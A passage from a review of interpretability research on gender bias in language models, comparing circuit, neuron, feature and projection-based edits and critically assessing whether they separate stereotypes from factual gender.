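When the expected answer was a name or a noun, the models gave it an average probability of 0.22% at most. Veloso and Schütze therefore focused on prompts that end in a pronoun or a gender word. For each kind of cue, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour, adding 10,000 edges at a time. They then ran each circuit on the prompts for the other kinds of cue. The table compares the circuits for factual nouns with those for stereotypes. The figures in brackets are the faithfulness of the circuit found for those prompts.

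| Model | Answer | Edges shared | Factual-noun circuit on stereotype prompts | Stereotype circuit on factual-noun prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | pronoun | 46% | 0.75 (0.89) | 0.87 (0.88) |
| Llama | gender word | 42% | 0.71 (0.80) | 0.83 (0.81) |
| Olmo | pronoun | 42% | 0.91 (1.02) | 0.98 (0.94) |
| Olmo | gender word | 39% | 0.70 (0.79) | 0.84 (0.86) |

The circuits found for stereotypes work about as well on factual nouns as the circuits found for those nouns, but the factual-noun circuits lose 9 to 14 points on stereotypes. Veloso and Schütze conclude that the two kinds of gender are severely entangled.

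Their choice of altered prompts weakens this conclusion. The altered prompt contained a word with the opposite factual gender, such as "man", for both "nurse" and "sister". The scores for "nurse" therefore mix the stereotype with the meaning of "man", as the total effects of Vig and colleagues did.

In the nurse task for GPT-2 small, the altered prompts accounted for 3.22 of the 4.10-logit difference between the two kinds of prompt. A circuit that carried only the meaning of "man", and had no preference after "nurse", would have a faithfulness of about 0.79. If the proportions are similar in Llama, the scores of 0.75 and 0.71 are no evidence that the factual-noun circuits carry stereotypes. The stereotype circuits' scores on factual nouns are unsurprising for the same reason.

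The units involved also depend heavily on the kind of answer the prompt asks for. In Llama, the four pronoun circuits had an average faithfulness of 0.85 on pronoun prompts but only 0.46 on prompts that ask for a gender word. The 100 most important MLP neurons showed the same pattern. When the answer was a pronoun, the sets for "nurse" and "sister" overlapped by 70%, but the sets for stereotyped cues overlapped by only 9% between pronoun and gender-word answers. Much of what the circuits share may therefore serve to produce "he" or "she", whatever the reason for the choice.

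### Zeroing the stereotype neurons

In a second experiment, Veloso and Schütze ranked MLP neurons by integrated gradients on stereotype prompts such as "The gender of the nurturing person is? Answer:". They set the top 10 or 50 to zero and compared the probabilities of three answers: the expected one, its opposite, and a neutral one ("they" or "person"). The table gives each answer's percentage share of the three for Llama.

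| Prompts | Neurons zeroed | Expected | Opposite | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | 0 | 67.66 | 28.90 | 3.43 |
| Stereotype | 10 | 63.59 | 26.38 | 10.03 |
| Stereotype | 50 | 47.03 | 23.81 | 29.16 |
| Factual | 0 | 91.49 | 7.17 | 1.33 |
| Factual | 10 | 90.12 | 7.92 | 1.96 |
| Factual | 50 | 79.86 | 12.38 | 7.77 |

Removing 50 neurons lowers the stereotypical answer by 20 points, most of which go to a neutral word. However, it also changes some answers to the factual prompts. Llama originally preferred the expected answer on all of these prompts, but after the ablation it preferred another answer on about 10% of them. With a benchmark that contained only the stereotype prompts, the removal would look like a success because this change would not be measured.

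DiFair, an older benchmark of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, shows the problem even more clearly. The ablation weakened the model's use of gender in general, not just its bias. The gap between the most likely masculine and feminine words shrank by about two thirds both on sentences with no clue to gender (from 6.48 points to 2.23) and on sentences that reveal the gender (from 45.57 to 15.30).

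The odds in the first table support the same conclusion. The ratio of expected to opposite answers fell from 2.3 to 2.0 on stereotype prompts and from 12.8 to 6.5 on factual prompts. In logits, these are reductions of roughly 20% and 27%, estimated from average probabilities. The neurons selected for stereotypes thus affected the choice between "he" and "she" at least as much when a word's meaning determined the answer as when a stereotype suggested it.

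Zeroing random neurons had no measurable effect. Veloso and Schütze also zeroed 50 neurons that ranked highly for the stereotype prompts but for no other kind of prompt. This left both preferences almost unchanged, which suggests that the neurons that matter for stereotypes are the shared ones. But excluding the shared neurons also excluded many of the strongest, so a weak effect was likely anyway.

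Part of the loss may have little to do with gender. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed the top five neurons for pronouns after stereotyped words in Olmo, the total number of personal pronouns among the ten most likely next words across all prompts fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. These neurons seem to help the model predict pronouns of any kind.

The size of the effect also depends on the type of ablation. Setting 50 neurons to their average value lowered the expected answer's share on factual prompts by 3 points in Llama and 33 in Olmo, while setting them to zero lowered it by 12 and 7 points. The experiments consistently show that ablation weakens factual gender, but they don't give a stable estimate of how much.

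The outputs of some shared neurons suggest why it gets worse. Neuron 6458 in layer 29 of Olmo raises the scores of "she" and "her" when its value is positive and those of "he" and "his" when it is negative. It ranked highly for names, for nouns such as "sister" and for stereotypes. A neuron this close to the output can contribute in all three cases without storing any association with nurses. The other shared neurons that Veloso and Schütze describe are also in the last third of the layers, so they provide little evidence about the early layers, where the association with an occupation seems to begin.

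### Removing features from Gemma

Shan and Mueller gave the chat version of Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or eight professions and told it to write a label after each. For gender, the labels were "Male" and "Female". They used 400 names, whose labels can be right or wrong, and 41 professions, for which any consistent preference for one label is a stereotype. They ran the same two tasks for race, and a fifth task in which the model labeled each profession with the level of education it requires.

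They measured bias as a Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ P(c) log₂ ( P(c) / R(c) )

where P(c) is the share of answers in category c and R(c) is a reference share, which for gender is one half. (Their normalised scores imply the base-2 logarithm.) The score for a profession is 0 if the model answers "Male" half of the time and 1 if it always gives the same gender.

They then set 100 sparse autoencoder features per layer to zero at the last token of each name or profession. They selected these features either by attribution or by correlation. For attribution, they used integrated gradients to estimate which features' removal would most change the probability of the model's answer. For correlation, they chose the features whose activity rose or fell most consistently with the label. The table shows the results for features selected on the name tasks.

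| Features removed | Name accuracy | Profession bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Gender: attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Gender: correlation | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Race: none | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Race: attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Race: correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |

Removing the features chosen by attribution reduced gender bias by 6% and race bias by 34%, with little or no loss of accuracy on names. Removing those chosen by correlation increased race bias by 24%. When Shan and Mueller chose the correlated features from the race and profession task instead, accuracy on names fell to 81.1% and bias still rose. A feature can correlate with race without causing the stereotyped answer, so removing it can impair recognition without reducing bias.

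For education, the ranking was reversed. Removing attribution features increased the divergence from US labour statistics by 75.5%, while removing correlated features reduced it by 30.7%. Without the attribution features, the model defaulted to "Bachelor" for almost everyone, which Shan and Mueller call "prior collapse". Its answers for counsellors went from 75% "Master" to 86% "Bachelor". It is doubtful that the improvement from removing correlated features reflects better knowledge, since the model then answered "High school" for teachers 12% of the time, which it had never done before.

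The 6% reduction in gender bias is weak evidence because nearly all of it comes from three of the 41 professions. Bias fell by 0.59 for cooks and by 0.54 each for CEOs and supervisors, but hardly changed for most other professions. Averaged over all 41, those three reductions account for 0.041 of the 0.042 fall. Each profession appeared only about eight times, so a single answer can change its score substantially. If the model answers "Male" for a CEO all eight times, the score is 1. If one answer changes, the score drops to 0.46, which matches the 0.54 fall for CEOs and supervisors. The 6% reduction could therefore come from as few as three changed answers.

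Shan and Mueller also tested the model on Winogender. Removing attribution features raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.6% on the 240 sentences that contradict a stereotype, while accuracy on the other 480 stayed at about 82% to 83%. This is better evidence of reduced bias, although all four ways of selecting features produced nearly the same gain. However, Winogender doesn't test whether the model kept its knowledge of gendered words. The right answer doesn't depend on whether the pronoun is "he" or "she", so a model that could no longer tell them apart might do just as well.

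The side effects also cast doubt on a clean separation. Removing the attribution features for gender and professions raised the perplexity of the model's answers by 70.5%, mostly because their formatting became untidy. When the prompt asked for the label before the word, removing features by attribution or correlation still lowered gender bias but also reduced accuracy on names. With the same prompt order, every method increased bias and reduced accuracy for race. Shan and Mueller conclude that the mechanisms are independent, but this seems to hold only for some prompts.

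### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies tested different knowledge, so they don't directly contradict each other. Shan and Mueller checked whether Gemma could still label "Santos" or "Asmita" as male or female. They did not test "sister" or "king", the words for which Veloso and Schütze found a loss. Accuracy can also stay high when a model's preference for the expected answer weakens. After Veloso and Schütze zeroed ten neurons, Llama still preferred the expected answer on 98.9% of the factual prompts, although the odds in favour of that answer had dropped.

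The interventions also differ in strength. Removing features from Gemma reduced bias by only 6%. Ablating ten neurons in Llama also had a small effect on stereotypes and did little harm to factual gender, which was seriously damaged only when 50 neurons were ablated. Nobody has shown that removing enough features from Gemma to eliminate most of its gender bias would leave factual gender intact.

Differences between features and neurons, or between Gemma and Llama, could still explain part of the disagreement. Shan and Mueller tried to extend their method to Llama, but the attribution scores from the available autoencoders were too low to use, so the two studies have no model in common.

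Both sets of results would fit a model in which "nurse" and "woman" lie on the same side of one gender direction, with "woman" further out. Weakening everything that reads this direction would then shrink the stereotyped and meaning-based preferences in proportion, roughly as happened on DiFair. No choice of units along that direction could separate the two preferences, so an edit would have to move "nurse" and leave "woman" in place.

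### Separating the signals by projection

In an earlier study, *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) did partly separate stereotypes from factual gender in two versions of BERT and in ELECTRA, another small masked model. They trained a probe that rotates the model's vectors and then learns two sets of weights for the rotated coordinates. One set predicts how strongly a profession shifts the model's preference between "he" and "she", and the other predicts the gender of a pronoun in the sentence. Between 18 and 80 coordinates carried the bias, depending on the model, and some of them also carried factual gender.

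One filter removed every bias coordinate, and a second kept those that mattered more for factual gender. The table shows the results of filtering the last layer. The first two columns of figures give the mean squared shift in the log odds of "he" against "she" when the model is given the noun, and the last gives the model's accuracy at filling in "she" or "her" in passages about named women.

| Model and filter | Neutral nouns | Gendered nouns | Female pronouns correct |
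|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, none | 0.504 | 6.177 | 71.2% |
| BERT-base, all bias removed | 0.136 | 2.914 | 53.1% |
| BERT-base, factual kept | 0.184 | 3.780 | 58.4% |
| ELECTRA, none | 0.367 | 1.360 | 62.4% |
| ELECTRA, all bias removed | 0.124 | 0.100 | 28.0% |
| ELECTRA, factual kept | 0.186 | 0.901 | 64.2% |

In ELECTRA, the second filter halved the bias of neutral nouns and kept about two thirds of the effect of nouns such as "king" and "actress". It also slightly improved pronoun predictions, perhaps because stereotypes had sometimes overridden the clue from a name. In BERT-base, both filters made predictions of female pronouns worse. So the signals for stereotypes and gendered meaning are not identical in these models, but they overlap enough that removing one damages the other.

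The design may exaggerate the separation between bias and factual gender. Limisiewicz and Mareček measured bias in the vector for a hidden pronoun and factual gender in the vector for a hidden noun, so some of the coordinates could differ because the model was predicting a different kind of word. The kind of word being predicted also made a large difference in GKnow. Limisiewicz and Mareček also acknowledge that a linear probe can miss information that the model encodes in other ways.

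### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would compare the two kinds of gender in one model, using the same sentences with only one noun swapped and "he" or "she" as the next word. To test the stereotype, the researcher would swap "nurse" for "carpenter" in prompts that contain no word with factual gender. To test meaning, the researcher would swap "sister" for "brother". Gemma-2-9B would be a good choice because autoencoders are already available for it, and the researcher could test its MLP neurons and trained directions on the same prompts.

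The researcher would select units from each swap and patch them into both kinds of prompt, adding units until the stereotype had shrunk by a fixed amount, such as half its size in logits. They would then measure entanglement as the share of the preference after "sister" that had disappeared. Patching random units with similar activity, and testing subject-verb agreement, would show how much of this loss came from general damage to the model.

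Answering this would also require patching the noun and the end of the prompt separately. If stereotype and word meaning are carried by separate units at the noun and merge later, patching the units at the noun should change the pronoun for "nurse" but not for "sister", while patching units at the end should change it for both. If the units at the noun are shared as well, zeroing them to remove the stereotype would also weaken the meaning of "sister".

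## Does switching off or editing gender units reduce bias?

Editing the units that a study has located usually reduces measured bias, but mostly by a modest amount, and the largest reductions tend to damage something else. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed neurons that mattered for stereotypes, they also weakened the association between "sister" and female in Llama and Olmo. Other researchers have retrained a few attention heads, removed directions from feed-forward layers, or filtered out neurons that other tasks need. Few of them made the same edit to random units for comparison, so it is often unclear whether locating the units helped.

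### Training ten attention heads

Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, looked for the attention heads in GPT-2 small that carry gender information to the last token of prompts such as "The nurse said that". They used the same counterfactual prompts as Vig and colleagues and selected heads in three ways: taking the ten with the largest indirect effects, using ACDC, and using DiffMask+, which adapts the mask search of De Cao and colleagues to learn a single mask for the whole dataset. All three methods mainly selected heads in the last four layers, and five heads appeared in every set.

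The researchers then trained only the selected heads on natural sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table gives averages over five training runs. Each of the three bias scores is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical option, so 0.5 means no preference. CrowS-Pairs is a set of sentence pairs that covers gender stereotypes beyond occupations. The perplexity figures are for Wikipedia text.

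| Part trained | CrowS-Pairs | Winobias | Occupation prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.7 |
| Ten heads (indirect effect) | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.6 |
| Ten heads (DiffMask+) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.8 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.7 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.7 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.2 |

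On CrowS-Pairs, only the located heads reduced bias. On WinoBias, the random heads did slightly better than the located ones, and training the last four attention layers did better than either. The random heads raised perplexity about as much as the located ones, so targeting the located heads didn't protect the model's general ability.

The random heads could come from any layer, while the located heads were mostly in late layers, so some of the located heads' advantage may come from their depth. Ten random heads from the last four layers would have been a better control.

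Unlike zeroing neurons, training did not lower the model's accuracy on a test of gender agreement, as in "the girl saw herself", which stayed at about 0.95. But the reduction in bias was small too. The best version of GPT-2 still preferred the stereotypical pronoun in 81% of the occupation prompts.

### Projecting gender out of feed-forward layers

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, edited the feed-forward layers of LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Their method, DAMA, starts with a measure that separates stereotype from meaning. For each occupation, they took the crowd workers' stereotype rating x_s and definition rating x_f, and fitted

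P(he) − P(she) = a_s · x_s + a_f · x_f + b

Here a_s is the influence of the stereotype, a_f is the influence of the word's meaning, and b is a general preference for "he".

To find the layers to edit, they added noise to the occupation's tokens and restored the output of one feed-forward block at a time. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the blocks that mattered most were in layers 0 to 5 at the occupation and layers 18 to 25 at the last token. They chose to edit the later layers because these seemed to carry less factual information about gender.

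For each prompt, they used gradient descent to find outputs of the block that would make the model predict "he", "she" or "they". They then used a statistical method, partial least squares, to find the directions in the block's real output that correlated most with those targets. If the columns of B are these directions and W₂ is the block's output matrix, the edited matrix is

W₂′ = (I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ) W₂

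The edited block can no longer write anything along the columns of B. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the edit removed 256 directions from each of nine layers. The table shows values before and after the edit. The WinoBias gap is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it.

| Model | Stereotype (a_s) | Meaning (a_f) | Winobias gap | Perplexity |
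|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.235 → −0.005 | 0.320 → 0.038 | 40.3 → 31.5 | 26.1 → 28.9 |
| 13B | 0.270 → 0.148 | 0.351 → 0.222 | 35.7 → 31.1 | 19.8 → 21.0 |
| 30B | 0.265 → 0.105 | 0.343 → 0.172 | 36.0 → 26.7 | 20.5 → 19.6 |
| 65B | 0.249 → 0.185 | 0.316 → 0.251 | 35.7 → 27.2 | 19.5 → 20.1 |

In the smallest model, DAMA removed the influence of the stereotype, but also 88% of the influence of meaning. In the other three, the stereotype coefficient fell by 45%, 60% and 26%, and the meaning coefficient by 37%, 50% and 21%. The two shrank almost in proportion, as we would expect if both lay along a shared gender direction. So the later layers may have contained more information about factual gender than the researchers had hoped.

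The edit also generalised only partly. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the stereotype coefficient dropped to zero, but the Winobias gap shrank by only about a fifth. Limisiewicz and colleagues describe the effect on general ability as minor, which fits the smaller models better than the largest. The 65-billion-parameter model's score on a set of easy science questions fell from 73.9% to 67.7%.

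For comparison, they trained the 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA reduced the stereotype coefficient by 39% and the meaning coefficient by only 18%. It therefore separated the two better than DAMA, but it nearly doubled the perplexity, from 26.1 to 51.1.

### Two neurons that other tasks need

*Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, by Zeping Yu and Sophia Ananiadou, shows how a search for gender neurons can pick out something else. In Llama-7B, they looked for neurons that help the model continue "The nurse is a" with "woman" and "The guard is a" with "man". Some behaved as expected, such as neuron 3114 in layer 20, which promotes words such as "herself" and "mother". Its activation was 1.09 on the nurse prompt and −0.03 on the guard prompt.

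Other high-ranking neurons, which Yu and Ananiadou call "general neurons", were active at the start token, a marker that opens every prompt. Zeroing two of these neurons, both in layer 2, reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 31.5% on a reading test and from 51.9% to 7.5% on arithmetic.

After the edit, the model answered "1" to the prompt "3+5=". The activation of a layer-19 neuron that promotes "eight" had dropped from 3.79 to 0.48, and the activations of two neurons in layers 11 and 12 had changed sign. Editing a layer-4 neuron from the nurse example instead changed those two activations by only 0.8% on average. Every later token can attend to the start token, so a large change there can affect much of the model.

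The general neurons carry no information about which gender to predict. The start token comes before the rest of the prompt, so its vector is the same whether the sentence is about a nurse or a guard, and patching these neurons at that position from one prompt to the other would have no effect. They probably ranked highly because the search measured what raises the probability of "woman", not what raises it relative to "man". Yu and Ananiadou suspect that these neurons promote common words in general.

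Their own editing method filters such neurons out. It starts with 150 high-ranking neurons, some of them in attention heads, and excludes those that matter mainly at the start token. It then zeroes each candidate and keeps 50 based on how this affects gender bias and arithmetic. The table compares this method with other edits to Llama-7B. A higher StereoSet score is better, and a lower Winogender score means less difference between genders.

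| Edit | StereoSet | Winogender | Reading | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 51.9% |
| 50 neurons, filtered | 61.6 | 0.81 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| 50 neurons closest to the output words | 59.1 | 0.95 | 63.5% | 52.0% |
| 50 neurons with the largest activations | 62.8 | 1.16 | 31.5% | 7.2% |
| 50 neurons, earlier ranking method | 70.4 | 0.73 | 28.5% | 2.0% |
| LoRA training | 65.3 | 0.63 | 55.5% | 54.2% |

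The neuron edit with the best bias scores nearly destroyed the model's arithmetic. StereoSet is meant to guard against this, because its score combines the share of stereotypical choices, SS, with the share of meaningful choices, LMS:

score = LMS · min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

But the combined score is a weak safeguard. A working model with an LMS of 95 and an SS of 69 scores 58.9, while a damaged model that chooses a meaningful word only 70% of the time, and picks between stereotype and anti-stereotype at random, scores 70. If a study reports only a bias score, damage to the model can therefore look like a reduction in bias.

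The filtered edit preserved ability well in all five models tested (three versions of Llama, plus Vicuna and Llava), but it reduced bias only slightly. The Winogender difference fell by 6% to 19%, and the StereoSet score rose by at most 3.1 points. LoRA training reduced bias more on both tests in every model, but it lowered scores on a set of science questions by 2 to 8 points, compared with at most 2.5 for the filtered edit. The arithmetic result slightly overstates how well the filtered edit preserves ability, because arithmetic also helped to select the neurons.

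### Why two searches found opposite ends of the model

Two studies from 2026 located gender-sensitive MLP neurons by comparing neuron activity on sentences that differ in gender. You et al. (2026) found them mainly in the earliest layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) found the strongest signal in the last layer of all three models they tested, which were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Salamandra-2B. Salamandra-2B was trained on more Spanish text than the Llama models.

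Part of the disagreement may come from their formulas. You and colleagues divided the difference in average activation by the neuron's usual variation σ:

d = (μ_g − μ_other) / √((σ_g² + σ_other²) / 2)

They combined this with two other measures of how exclusively a neuron responds to one gender. Martra and colleagues instead averaged the raw difference between paired prompts, such as "A man approached the officer" and "A woman approached the officer":

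BiasScore = average of | ā₁ − ā₂ |

Suppose an early neuron's activation differs by 0.02 between genders and usually varies by 0.02, while a late neuron's differs by 0.2 and usually varies by 1. The first method ranks the early neuron higher because its d is 1, compared with 0.2 for the late neuron. The second method ranks the late neuron higher because its raw difference is ten times as large. If activations tend to grow with depth, the raw score will be higher in late layers even when the signal there is less distinct.

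The concentration in early layers isn't universal either. On the larger of two datasets, 47% of the neurons that You and colleagues selected in Llama and 78% of those in Qwen were in the first six layers. On the smaller dataset, 41% of the Llama neurons were in the first six layers and 43% were in the last six.

### Controlling gendered wording

You et al. tested the gender neurons by asking the models to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or gender-neutral form. For a feminine rewrite, they switched off the masculine and neutral neurons, then counted gendered words. On the larger dataset, the share of feminine words rose by 0.89 percentage points in Llama and 0.17 in Qwen, while masculine and neutral words became slightly rarer. In sentences of about 20 words, that is roughly one extra feminine word in every six sentences for Llama and one in every thirty for Qwen.

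Human raters saw a clearer improvement. They judged 94% to 99% of the rewrites to have the requested gender, compared with 85% to 87% without the intervention. One rater thought the rewrites preserved the meaning less often with the intervention (86% compared with 93%), and the other saw no loss.

Neutral wording was the hardest to control. The share of neutral words rose in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset, and fell by 0.31 points in Llama on the larger dataset. Vig and colleagues had similarly found no distinct group of neurons for "they" in GPT-2.

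Two older selection methods caused much larger unwanted changes. Keeping only the feminine neurons that one of them chose reduced feminine words in Qwen by 3.80 points. But small side effects are weak evidence that a method selects neurons precisely, since switching off a few unimportant neurons would also change little.

The smallest effects may be noise. In Qwen on the smaller dataset, the feminine share rose by 0.07 points with the chosen thresholds, but other thresholds gave results from a fall of 0.22 points to a rise of 0.08. These experiments measure whether a model follows a request for a particular gender, not whether it assumes that a nurse is a woman.

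### When zeroing pushes bias in both directions

Martra and colleagues zeroed between 1 and 40 neurons for a demographic category and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people. The text determines the answer to some questions but not to others, where a consistent choice reveals a stereotype.

Their most detailed results concern religion. Zeroing five neurons in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model lowered the bias score from 5.3% to 3.7% on undetermined questions but raised it from 3.7% to 4.6% on determined ones. Zeroing 40 neurons raised both scores to about 6.6%. In the 3-billion-parameter model, zeroing 20 neurons lowered the score from 6.0% to 1.5% on undetermined questions and from 3.8% to −1.7% on determined ones.

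BiasScore does not account for direction, so it selects both neurons that strengthen a stereotype and neurons that weaken it. Martra and colleagues infer that these neurons regulate bias rather than store it. But a mixture of neurons with opposite effects would explain the results regardless of each neuron's role.

*Integrated gap gradients*, a method from *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024), takes into account whether a neuron increases or reduces bias. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* describes the method as applying integrated gradients to the gap between a more and a less biased answer. A neuron with a high score widens the gap, so zeroing that neuron should narrow it.

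Martra and colleagues zeroed gender neurons in only one model, Salamandra-2B. In one Spanish example, a girl says that she wants to be a pilot. In the original model's continuation, the adults felt sorry for her. After the edit, they thought it was a great idea but couldn't imagine her flying. One example can't show whether bias fell overall. Zeroing the neurons also noticeably changed the model's answers to questions about religion, so the neurons were not specific to gender.

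After the edits, the 1-billion-parameter Llama kept an average of 99.5% of its scores on general tests. Martra and colleagues conclude that demographic processing and general ability depend on separable circuits. However, they zeroed at most 40 of 131,072 neurons and reported no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. Comparing paired prompts would also have tended to exclude general neurons like those in Llama-7B, because activity at the start token is the same in both prompts and cancels out.

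### What ordinary debiasing changes

Debiasing usually involves changing how a model is trained, without selecting particular units to edit. In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) applied two such methods to GPT-2 small and used mediation analysis to see how the model's internals had changed. One method, counterfactual data augmentation, rebalances the training text by swapping gendered words, such as "her" and "his". The other increases dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, to weaken associations between words.

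The total effect on occupation prompts fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with data augmentation and to 1.86 with dropout. The indirect effects of neurons were concentrated in the embeddings and the first layer after them, and changed most there. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that the harmful associations may originate in those layers. The evidence for this is weak, because patches at the occupation have their largest effects in early layers, so the same proportional reduction in every layer would also produce the largest change there.

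The total effects need to be read with caution. For the original model, the study reports 3.96 for male occupations and 30.23 for female ones but 2.87 overall, which can't be an average over the two groups because it is lower than both. A fall in the total effect could also mean that debiasing weakened the link between "man" and "he" instead of the stereotype.

Attention changed less clearly, and the stereotypical pattern was still present in the model debiased by data augmentation. One of its three strongest heads was 5-10, which Vig and colleagues had identified as attending from a pronoun to the stereotypical noun. In "The driver transported the housekeeper to job because she", this head put about 0.5 of its attention on the second part of "housekeeper", compared with 0.2 when the pronoun was "he".

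Other tests gave conflicting results about whether the debiasing had worked. On CrowS-Pairs, the share of stereotypical choices fell from 56.9% to 55.0% with data augmentation but rose to 57.6% with dropout, the method with the lower total effect. On SEAT, which measures associations between sentence vectors, both methods made several of GPT-2's gender associations stronger.

Further training can produce an even more misleading result. When Jeoung and Diesner trained the original GPT-2 to detect toxic comments, its total effect fell to 0.12, and they suggest that such training may itself reduce bias. But Vig and colleagues also measured 0.12 in a GPT-2 with random weights, so the new training may instead have destroyed much of the model's ability to predict pronouns.

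### Does knowing the location help?

The best evidence that editing reduces gender bias comes from *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024). This study compared a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical version of a network, found the weights that differed, and edited them in one version using the other as a reference. Editing less than 0.5% of the weights was enough to control gender bias, while editing weights chosen without this comparison changed it little or not at all. However, the method needs a version of the model with the opposite stereotype, both to find the weights and to set their new values. The other studies had no such reference.

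Random controls support the more limited claim that the neurons Veloso and Schütze located influence the output, since zeroing random neurons had no measurable effect on gender. In GPT-2 small, the located heads beat random heads on only two of three bias tests. Limisiewicz and colleagues did not compare their layers with a random selection, but they found that including the last two layers in the edit made both bias and perplexity worse. Their tracing had already suggested that those layers counteract the bias, so in this case location helped predict where an edit would fail.

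Research on factual knowledge suggests that finding where a model carries information may not show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts where editing a fact will succeed. The tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained. Tracing shows where information passes in an ordinary run, but an edit can insert new information at a different point in the model. The same could be true of gender, since LLaMA's early and late feed-forward layers both carried it and Limisiewicz and colleagues edited only the late ones.

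The comparison with LoRA is inconclusive because the methods differ in both where and how they edit the model. A fair test would apply the same training to the located units and to random units in the same layers, then compare how much bias falls when both edits cause the same loss of general ability and knowledge of factual gender.
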